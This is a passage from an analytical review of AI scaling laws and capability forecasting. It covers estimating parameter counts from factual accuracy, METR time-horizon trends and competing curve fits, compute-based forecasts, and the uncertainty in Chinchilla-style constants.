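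The 809 rows provide less evidence than 809 independent models would. Of the models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 770 derive from 211 base models, and each fine-tuned version is assigned the same training data count as its base. Mertens and colleagues partly allow for this by grouping the standard errors by developer.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

The same kind of formula can also estimate a model's parameter count from its score. Developers of proprietary models rarely publish this number, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates it from factual accuracy. (This is not the Li who led the Farseer paper.) The idea is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store a fact like the founding year of an obscure museum, and storage takes parameters. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

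Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity, later removing 89 that were ambiguous. The hardest ask about little-known institutions and computer scientists with few citations. A model's accuracy A is the average over the tiers, and the fitted line is

A = 0.24 + 0.159·log₁₀N

where N is the number of parameters in billions and the intercept is the value that Li's published estimates imply. Solving for N turns an accuracy into a size. An accuracy of 60% gives about 180 billion parameters, and each additional point multiplies the estimate by about 1.16.

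The line fits 93 open models from 19 developers with an R² of 0.91. But those models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and over such a wide range R² can be high even when individual estimates are poor. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which is more informative, the median error is a factor of 1.48, with 72% of the models within a factor of 2 and 86% within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for an estimate of 1 trillion parameters it runs from about 300 billion to 3 trillion.

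| Model | True size | Estimate divided by true size |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | 70 billion | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| Several small Qwen models | various | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 0.17 |

Nvidia built Nemotron-70B from Llama 3.1 70B, so the three largest overestimates are all for related models, and their errors are not independent. Li attributes the underestimate for Llama 4 Scout to its frequent refusals to answer. Li also excluded some models that refused too often or had lost knowledge in later training, leaving 93. Users can't always tell whether a proprietary model has either problem, so errors in practice are likely to be larger.

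The line is straight partly because of how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them into tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the next smaller one doesn't, and Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong. If each open landmark answered exactly the questions in its own tier and the easier ones, accuracy would rise from 1/7 at 0.5 billion parameters to 5/7 at 1 trillion. That is a slope of 0.173 per tenfold increase in size, close to the fitted 0.159, so the scatter of the other models around the line is a more important finding than the line itself.

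The scoring rule matters as much as the fit when estimating the size of proprietary models. Li counts refusals as wrong answers, which gives successive versions of Claude Opus estimated parameter counts of 892 billion (4.5), 1.3 trillion (4.6), 538 billion (4.7) and 236 billion (4.8). Li attributes the lower estimates for later versions to more frequent refusals, not smaller models, and treats such figures as lower bounds. Penalising wrong answers changes R² by at most 0.03 but moves individual estimates by a factor of 2 or 3, depending on the developer, so a good fit to the open models can't show which rule is right for the closed ones. The largest estimates, such as 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, are also extrapolations, since only two of the 93 models have more than about 1 trillion parameters.

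Li also estimated how factual accuracy changes over time at a fixed model size. Other researchers have found that the model size needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves about every 3.5 months. At that rate, factual accuracy would rise by 0.0129 a month. Across 100 open models, it rose by 0.0013 a month, with an interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. The top of that interval corresponds to a halving time of nearly 14 months. So the size needed for a given level of factual knowledge may be shrinking, but much more slowly than for reasoning.

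### Is one capability score enough?

Li's comparison suggests that a single score will miss something, since two small models from different years may know equally many facts but differ greatly at reasoning. This is compatible with one component explaining nearly 80% of the variation between Ruan and colleagues' models, because the unexplained variation still allows sizable errors. If scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, explaining 80% of the variance leaves an error of about 9 points. Three components explain 97%, which reduces the error to about 3.5 points.

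The 80% also depends on the mix of models. Ruan and colleagues' dataset includes models with 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and the large ones beat the small ones at almost everything. If the standard deviation of general ability were half as large, as it might be among models of similar size, and everything else varied as before, the first component's share of the variance would fall from 80% to 50%. A single score is therefore better at separating strong models from weak ones than at predicting which of two strong models will win on a particular benchmark.

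Ruan and colleagues found that three components gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. Cai and colleagues chose four skills using AIC, which fell sharply from one skill to three and levelled off after four. They picked the point where the curve flattened, although their stated rule requires the minimum. As printed, their AIC formula combines the average log-likelihood per family with the full penalty for constants, which would make the penalty 170 times too heavy, so it is probably a misprint. The evidence for choosing between three and four skills is weak, but the evidence against using only one is stronger, because both analyses improve substantially with a second and third dimension.

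However, model families that are good at one skill tend to be good at others, which is why a single score works as well as it does. Cai and colleagues estimate a correlation above 0.5 between a family's logic ability and its abilities in mathematics and common sense. Developers can still improve one skill more than the rest. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, the gap in compute efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. A general capability score would underestimate those models on mathematics and overestimate the others, no matter how many benchmarks it included.

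## Can a formula in calendar time predict frontier capability?

Because the compute used to train frontier models is rarely public, many forecasters fit capability against calendar time alone. They usually use METR's time horizon instead of a benchmark score, because a time horizon has no upper limit. Curves with very different shapes fit past data about equally well, but they reach the same milestone years apart. Several published forecasts had already proved wrong by February 2026.

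### METR's two regressions

METR gets from test results to a trend in two steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 software tasks, which take a person anything from about a second to around 30 hours. Examples include spotting a shell script in a list (3 seconds) and speeding up a trading simulator (8 hours). Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. AI models then attempt the same tasks, now six times each. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve,

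p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, because similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together.

For example, METR first measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes, and the forum user tdo (2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*. These two horizons give β = 0.815, so the curve predicts 89% success on ten-minute tasks, 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

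The second step is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon:

ln h = b₀ + b₁·(release date)

The doubling time is ln 2/b₁. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months from 13 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. They extended the line and expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

The second step treats each estimated horizon as exact and reduces each model's runs to a single point. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in METR's current public dataset, but only ten of the models in it have horizons of 100 minutes or more, so the trend at the frontier rests on about ten points.

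### What changed in 2026

In January, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks, with more long ones, and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed different software to run, or had never been near the frontier. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure in AXRP episode 47 (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR notes that the new estimates generally lie inside the old confidence intervals, but this is mainly because those intervals were wide.

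The doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the fit. In the January data it was about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, which correspond to growth of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 times per year. METR's formula has two free parameters, but the start date acts as a third, and it matters more than most choices of curve.

In March METR corrected its regularisation, a penalty that pulls fitted constants towards zero. If the penalty makes the slope β too small, the fitted curve is too flat, and for a model that solves most of the tasks it falls to 50% success at too long a task length. That probably explains why the correction lowered recent horizons.

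METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR added the warning along with Claude Mythos Preview, which it estimated at 16 hours or more. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few tasks are long enough for that. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers more than a year of progress. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

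The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that 29% of tasks have an expert's guess instead of a measured human time. A statistician who works with METR has written that only about five of the thirty longest tasks have measured times.

Forecasters often handle the 16-hour limit by dropping every model measured above it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this and extends METR's line to horizons of a working week, month and year. The rule is sensible, but it makes the recent end of the line too low. If several new models have true horizons of exactly 16 hours, the rule drops the ones METR happened to measure too high and keeps the ones it measured too low.

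METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November. The new task suite includes far longer tasks than the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

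### The case for the exponential

An exponential with only two constants has fitted the growth of time horizons from seconds to hours. On models up to March 2025, METR found that it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). In *Think Fast*, the exponential also fitted better than both on tasks without written reasoning, with a doubling time of 246 to 387 days depending on the type of question.

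Errors in the level of the horizon do little harm to this formula's forecasts. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the trend line would keep its slope, but each milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings (log₂10) later than forecast. At seven months per doubling, that is a delay of about two years. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, with very different horizon levels.

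The exponential has predicted the speed of growth less well. In January 2026, Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026) forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. On 5 March she wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative, because METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours with ten months left in the year.

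### The case for a plateau

Exponential growth in a technology usually ends, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a plateau about as well. Their simplest formula has three constants,

h = γ/(1 + e^−(δ₁·d + δ₂))

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Fitted to METR's 15 frontier models up to November 2025, the curve has its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, on 6 June 2025.

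Their main formula splits a model's ability into two parts:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here b(d) is the ability of the base model and r(d) is the ability added by training it to reason, which is zero for models without reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve, and the formula has six constants in all, compared with two in METR's line. Ge and colleagues find that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. In their model, scaling up data and model size drove the early growth, reasoning became the main driver as that growth slowed, and progress will stop unless something else replaces reasoning. This is the best argument for a plateau, because it explains how a trend can look exponential for years without any single exponential cause.

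The fit itself is weaker evidence. This table gives each curve's mean squared error on the horizons, in squared minutes.

| Curve | Error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested every curve only on the data used for fitting, because there are so few models. They also note that the rows are not directly comparable, since the fits minimised different quantities. The last row shows how much this matters. Its formula becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ is zero, so it can match METR's curve exactly, yet its error is eight times as large.

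Scoring the fits by squared error in minutes also favours the S-curve. A 20% miss on a 160-minute horizon adds 1,600 times as much to the total as a 20% miss on a 4-minute horizon, so the score depends almost entirely on a few models from 2025. METR's line minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, where the two misses count equally.

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows like e^(kx) before the first inflection and flattens after the last. In between, the growth rate drops by one each time a curve passes its inflection, so with three curves it goes from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. On a logarithmic chart, such a product would slow down steadily, but METR's chart has become steeper since 2024. The theorem therefore explains a plateau but not the recent steepening.

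The single S-curve had already failed when the preprint came out on 9 February 2026. The curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, in early June 2025. METR's time horizons when the preprint came out were 92 minutes for o3, released seven weeks before the inflection, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released about five weeks after it. A curve near both points is at roughly 100 minutes at the inflection, so its ceiling is a little above three hours. METR had measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes on the same suite in December 2025.

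METR's own objection is more general. A logistic curve fitted only to data from its left-hand side can have almost any ceiling, because small changes in the data move the ceiling enormously.

### The case for faster growth

A common formula for growth faster than exponential makes each doubling of the horizon shorter than the last by a fixed fraction. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/0.1 = 40 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at that point. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI can do any task a person can do, however long it takes.

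The clearest evidence that progress has sped up is the fall in the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to about four. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between 2023 and early 2025, so even a constant doubling time after that would have meant that underlying ability was growing faster than before.

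One mechanism for faster growth is that AI speeds up AI research. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and attributed most of it to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

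The best-known published forecast of this kind, the superexponential line in the 2025 scenario AI 2027, initially overestimated progress. A commenter on tdo's post read the line as predicting an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was about 42 minutes, roughly 2.5 doublings lower. At four months per doubling, the line was about ten months ahead of actual progress.

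A single break in the trend would also look like acceleration for a while. The doubling time could have shortened once, when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and been constant before and after. Continuing acceleration would shorten it again, but METR's suite had too few long tasks to show whether that happened.

### Four curves through the same data

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, tests the competing shapes with one statistical model. It replaces METR's two steps with a single item-response model, the kind that exam designers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions:

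logit(p) = a·(θ − b)

θ is the AI model's ability, b the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's curves have no such term.

Ability then follows one of four trends over time. A straight line has two constants and means that the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic has three constants and bends upwards. A power law also has three, but can bend either way. An S-curve has four and levels off.

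All four trends fit about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores, which add up the log probability of each removed data point, differ by at most about 6 on the January data and about 3 when older models are included. If each data point is one AI model's result on one task, as is usual, this is a weak test of the trends, because the model's ability can still be estimated from its other results. Leaving out all results from the newest AI models would be a much stricter test.

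The forecasts for the 50% horizon separate quickly. The table gives the average crossing date for each trend, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Trend in ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
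| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year horizon comes from the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027 and ties that horizon to fully automated coding. It equals 1,500 months, so reaching it from a one-month horizon takes 10.6 doublings. The straight line completes those doublings in 46 months, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The quadratic completes them in 25 months, an average of about 2.4 months per doubling. Only the straight line has a single doubling time.

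The fitted power law bends upwards, so within that formula the data don't support growth slower than exponential. The data contain almost no information about the date at which a fifth curve reaches infinity, because the estimate barely moved from the prior. All the intervals are too narrow because the model treats human times as exact.

The reanalysis makes a second claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For a task of average difficulty for its length, the item-response model gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. For a task drawn at random from all tasks of the same length, it gives 0.8 minutes, because the hard ones lower the average success rate. METR's figure was 15 minutes. This claim is much shakier than the first. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curves use every attempt at each length, so they already include the hard tasks, and the author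 conceded that he had described METR's method wrongly. The statistician who works with METR built a similar model, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Part of the gap may come from tasks whose human completion times were guessed, which add noise that the reanalysis counts as variation in difficulty.

### Why the 50% and 80% trends run parallel

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons but grew at a similar rate. The similar growth follows from METR's curve if β is the same for every model. At 80% success, (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, and this ratio stays fixed when β does. A ratio of 5 corresponds to β = 0.86.

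A toy model explains the growth as well. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as n independent steps, each with a probability ε of failing, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task that a model completes with probability q has about

n = ln(1/q)/ε

steps. With ε = 1%, the 50% horizon is 69 steps and the 80% horizon 22. Halving ε doubles both, to 138 and 45. If error falls as a power law in compute, and compute grows exponentially over time, then ε falls exponentially and both horizons rise exponentially at the same rate. An ordinary power law for a bounded error rate thus becomes an exponential without limit.

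The toy model gets the direction right, but it fixes the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon at ln 2/ln 1.25, or 3.1, whereas METR measured about 5. The model also implies that every task of a given length has the same chance of success. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Differences between tasks therefore explain much of the fall in success with length, which would make the curve flatter and the ratio larger.

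The horizon curve alone cannot show which explanation is right. A 50% success rate could mean that the AI has an even chance on every task, or that half the tasks are easy for it and half are impossible. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes this point formally and shows that repeated runs on the same task can distinguish the two cases. The choice of curve doesn't help much either. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits mathematics problems with a success rate that decays exponentially in human time, as in the toy model, and ranks AI models nearly the same way as METR's logistic curve.

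The parallel trends may not hold outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Taking the middle of each range and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons.

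| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, from a much lower level, while the 80% horizon barely moved because the curve became flatter. Each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the data. But the result agrees with the main complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique, that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A forecast of the 50% horizon alone would not show the slower growth at 80%.

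### Replacing the date with compute

Time does not cause progress, so a formula in calendar time breaks when its causes change speed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace the date with compute. They assume that the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the efficiency of algorithms:

Y = F(A·C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

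dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b)·E^λ

The exponent b makes new ideas harder to find as A grows. Dividing by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ/A^b. That rate can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/b times that of E. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and C and E grow at the same rate, then

growth of Y = γ·(1 + λ/b)·growth of compute

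The exponents don't need to be estimated separately, because the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth gives their combined effect. If the horizon doubles every 7 months and the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon will double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the plain trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon and more of its growth happens after compute growth slows.

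They tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share their training methods. A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each group, and 95% after they adjusted compute with the Chinchilla form for models that had too little data for their size. They do not consider this decisive because they inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, tested only two families, and saw the points level off slightly at the top. In their analysis of benchmark scores, Mertens and colleagues also found a flatter slope on compute among larger models.

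The formula's most important assumption is in the equation for A, which leaves out labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms ever faster without extra compute. An appendix adds researchers' labour, so that the growth of algorithms depends on a weighted average of growth in compute and growth in labour. If AI systems do an increasing share of the labour, the horizon can grow faster while compute keeps growing at its old pace, and METR's findings at Anthropic seem to fit this pattern. The formula would then be too pessimistic about the effect of a compute slowdown, though limited compute could still hold back experiments.

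### Forecasts for 2026 against the measurements

The exponentials often start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on the current suite. METR measured Opus 4.6, released 346 days later, at about 12 hours.

| Formula | Implied | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.1 hours in February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Doubling every 131 days | 6.2 hours in February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
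| Doubling every 89 days | 14.8 hours in February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Single S-curve | ceiling a little above 3 hours | 4.8 hours in November 2025 |
| AI 2027's superexponential line | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | about 42 minutes |

The seven-month exponential predicted poorly, but the error in its starting point matters too. If it starts from the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval, 106 minutes, it reaches 5.4 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The two faster exponentials did better, but they had an easier prediction to make, since METR estimated them in January 2026, only weeks before Opus 4.6, from models released up to November 2025. In the earlier example with six models, a line and a quadratic gave 6.7 and 9.2 hours for the same date, so one measurement whose interval spans a factor of twelve cannot show which is better.

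The table has no row for the compute formula because OpenAI's projected compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028. With the factor estimated from 2018 to 2025, the formula gives roughly the same predictions as the seven-month exponential, and its predictions were too low for the same reason.

Ge and colleagues' split formula can still be tested. After 6 June 2026, the reasoning factor can at most double, whatever its constants, and so can the base factor, so the horizon can never reach four times its value on that date. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, it would pass that limit in late February 2027, though detecting this would require METR's new long tasks to measure horizons of several days.

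## What does an interpretable formula explain, and what does it leave undecided?

METR's trend line for time horizons has only two constants and is easy to read, but it doesn't explain why horizons grow. The date is only a proxy for compute, better algorithms and everything else that changed over the same period. Researchers often call such formulas interpretable, but the word can mean three different things.

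### Readable, meaningful, true

A formula may be readable, meaning that a person can work it out by hand and see what happens when an input doubles. Symbolic regression mostly rewards this property, because its complexity measure only counts the nodes in the expression. A formula may also have meaningful terms, each of which a researcher can put into words, such as "the extra loss from too little data". Or it may describe the actual mechanism, so that each term corresponds to a real cause, and changing that cause changes its term but not the others.

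A formula can be easy to read without reflecting a plausible mechanism. LaSR's formula for BIG-Bench fits on one line, but it gives every model the same score when the prompt contains no examples, and it is hard to think of a mechanism that would cause this.

Even meaningful terms can be misleading. Hoffmann and colleagues identify the constant E in the Chinchilla form with the entropy of natural text, which is the same whatever curve is fitted to the data. But a study of code models shows that the fitted value of an irreducible loss changes with the choice of curve.

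### Two formulas for the same code models

*Scaling Laws for Code* fits two formulas to the same 117 runs, and they imply opposite things about the limits of scaling. The runs form a grid of nine model sizes and 13 amounts of public GitHub code, from 2 to 128 billion tokens. The smallest model has 0.2 billion parameters and the largest 3.18 billion, although the paper's text puts the upper limit at 3.8 billion. The Chinchilla fit is

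L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

and the fit of Farseer, the nine-constant formula whose pieces Li and colleagues picked from a short list of transformations, is

L = exp(−0.0047·N^0.239 − 0.8188) + exp(62.8936·N^(−0.0614) − 14.0414)·D^(−exp(−0.0209·N^0.1943 − 0.1826))

The mean relative error is 1.03% for Chinchilla and 0.82% for Farseer, a 20% reduction. Four useless extra constants would lower the typical error on 117 runs by only about 2%, so Farseer probably captures something real. As N and D grow without limit, the Chinchilla fit approaches a loss of 0.2193, while the Farseer fit approaches e^(−14.04), or 0.0000008. The paper calls this an irreducible loss of zero and takes it as a hint that scaling may have no ceiling.

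N and D are raw counts, so a billion parameters is entered as 10⁹. With these units, the Chinchilla formula reproduces the paper's predictions almost exactly, and the Farseer formula comes out about 0.5% low, probably because the printed constants are rounded. The paper doesn't state the unit of loss. It is probably bits per character, since the paper plots its code results next to the original Farseer study's natural-language results, which use that unit. The unit doesn't affect the comparison between the two formulas, but it does affect what the floor of 0.2193 means. If the floor is in bits per character and a token averages four characters, it equals about 0.61 nats per token, nearly three times what it would be if 0.2193 were already in nats per token.

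The table gives each formula's value at one point inside the grid and three outside it. The last column compares each run's compute with that of the largest run in the grid.

| Model size and training data | Chinchilla | Farseer | Gap | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 billion parameters, 32 billion tokens | 0.297 | 0.295 | 0.7% | inside the grid |
| 30 billion parameters, 128 billion tokens | 0.261 | 0.241 | 7% | 9 times |
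| 30 billion parameters, 896 billion tokens | 0.244 | 0.219 | 10% | 66 times |
| 70 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 0.232 | 0.183 | 21% | 1,700 times |

Inside the grid, the gap between the two formulas' predictions is smaller than either formula's average error, but they divide the loss differently. For the 1.13-billion-parameter model, the part due to limited data is 0.056 under Chinchilla and 0.073 under Farseer. With unlimited data, the same model would reach a loss of 0.241 under Chinchilla and 0.222 under Farseer. A developer would therefore get different estimates of how much additional data would help, even at a size where the formulas predict nearly the same loss.

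The paper also reports results for three more models, each trained with about twice the compute of the largest run in the grid. Chinchilla's predictions were too high for all three, by 1.7% to 3.5%, while Farseer's errors were between 0.1% and 1.0%. This is decent evidence for Farseer's accuracy just outside the grid. The three runs used 20, 150 and 424 tokens per parameter, so they also test each formula's predictions about how best to divide compute between model size and data. Both formulas correctly predicted the lowest loss at 150. Both also predicted a lower loss at 424 than at 20, but the measured loss was higher at 424 (0.2585, compared with 0.2568 at 20). The difference is small and there is only one run at each setting, but it suggests that both fits overstate the need for data that the paper reports as its main finding.

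The run in the table that would separate the formulas more clearly with the least compute is a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 128 billion tokens. The formulas' predictions differ by 7% there, well above the error of either fit. The amount of data is still inside the grid, so the run would mainly test what happens as models grow. A fair test would first refit both formulas with the three extra runs included.

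It is harder to settle whether the loss has an irreducible floor. Both variable terms in the Chinchilla formula are positive, so any run with a loss below 0.2193 would refute a floor at that value. Farseer predicts that a 30-billion-parameter model would just reach that loss after one pass through the paper's whole corpus of 896 billion tokens. But researchers could then refit the Chinchilla formula with a lower floor, so no finite number of runs can show that there is no floor.

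The paper's appendix therefore gives a theoretical argument for a floor near zero. In a finite dataset, almost every passage of 4,095 tokens occurs only once, so only one token ever follows it and the entropy of that next token in the dataset is zero. The argument fails because a passage can be unique and still unpredictable. A sequence of 4,095 coin flips will almost certainly never occur twice, yet the next flip still has one bit of entropy. A model that had memorised its training data could reach zero loss on that data, but the paper measures loss on code that the models have not seen.

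### Coefficients that trade off against exponents

Some constants are uncertain even when the formula is settled. Statisticians call a constant identifiable if data can determine its value. In a scaling law, the data often determine a power law quite well but leave its coefficient and exponent individually uncertain.

Bryant and Liu avoid the problem by dividing each input by its typical value. Writing the data term that way shows where the problem comes from:

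B/D^β = K·(D/D₀)^(−β)

where D₀ is a typical amount of data in the grid and K is the size of the term there. The runs lie on both sides of D₀, so they fix K well. B is the value of the term at D = 1, for a model trained on a single token. To get B, the fit has to extend the curve from 15.8 billion tokens, the typical value in the Chinchilla runs, down to one. On a logarithmic scale that distance is ln(15.8 billion), or 23.5, and it multiplies any error in β. An error of 0.02 in β, which is one standard error in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, changes ln B by 0.47 and B by a factor of 1.6.

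Lowering β from 0.3658 to 0.3458 and B from 2,085 to about 1,300 leaves the predicted loss unchanged at 15.8 billion tokens. At the ends of the grid, 5 and 500 billion tokens, the same change moves the loss by only −0.013 and +0.008. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart's colours only to within about 0.01, so they could not distinguish these two pairs of constants from any single run, though 240 runs together give some information. When they put back the five outliers they had excluded, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, and β rose to 0.452.

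A combination of constants may still be stable when the individual constants are not. At the best split of a fixed compute budget C, the last bit of compute must help equally whichever way a developer spends it, which requires

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

The best model size therefore grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). The value of a is 0.512 with the outliers and 0.513 without them.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs. An interval as narrow as Hoffmann's would therefore take about 2,500 times the 240 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues used, or 600,000, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues trained a little over 400.

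The narrow interval and the faulty constants had the same cause. The optimiser averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors explained. The resulting values were so small that it stopped early in the main fit and in every bootstrap refit. The constants hardly moved from their starting values, so the refits agreed with one another and made the estimates look more precise than they were.

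*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) has since re-extracted the data from the original chart and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide around 0.50. It also reproduces the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished main fit, a common shortcut. This probably matters only if the optimiser also stops early, since it should do little harm in a full run. In April 2024 the blog Shape of Code reported mistakes in Besiroglu and colleagues' data extraction, but the agreement with the new extraction suggests they had little effect on the interval's width.

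Even with the corrected uncertainty, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more. At 10²⁶ operations, that range corresponds to a model with between 0.6 and 2 trillion parameters. Under their central constants, though, the choice hardly affects the loss, which is 1.880 at 20 tokens per parameter, 1.882 at 4 and 1.881 at 40. Training at 4 tokens per parameter, the worst of the three, is equivalent to wasting about 16% of the compute, which is a lot of money at that scale but a small error for a forecast.

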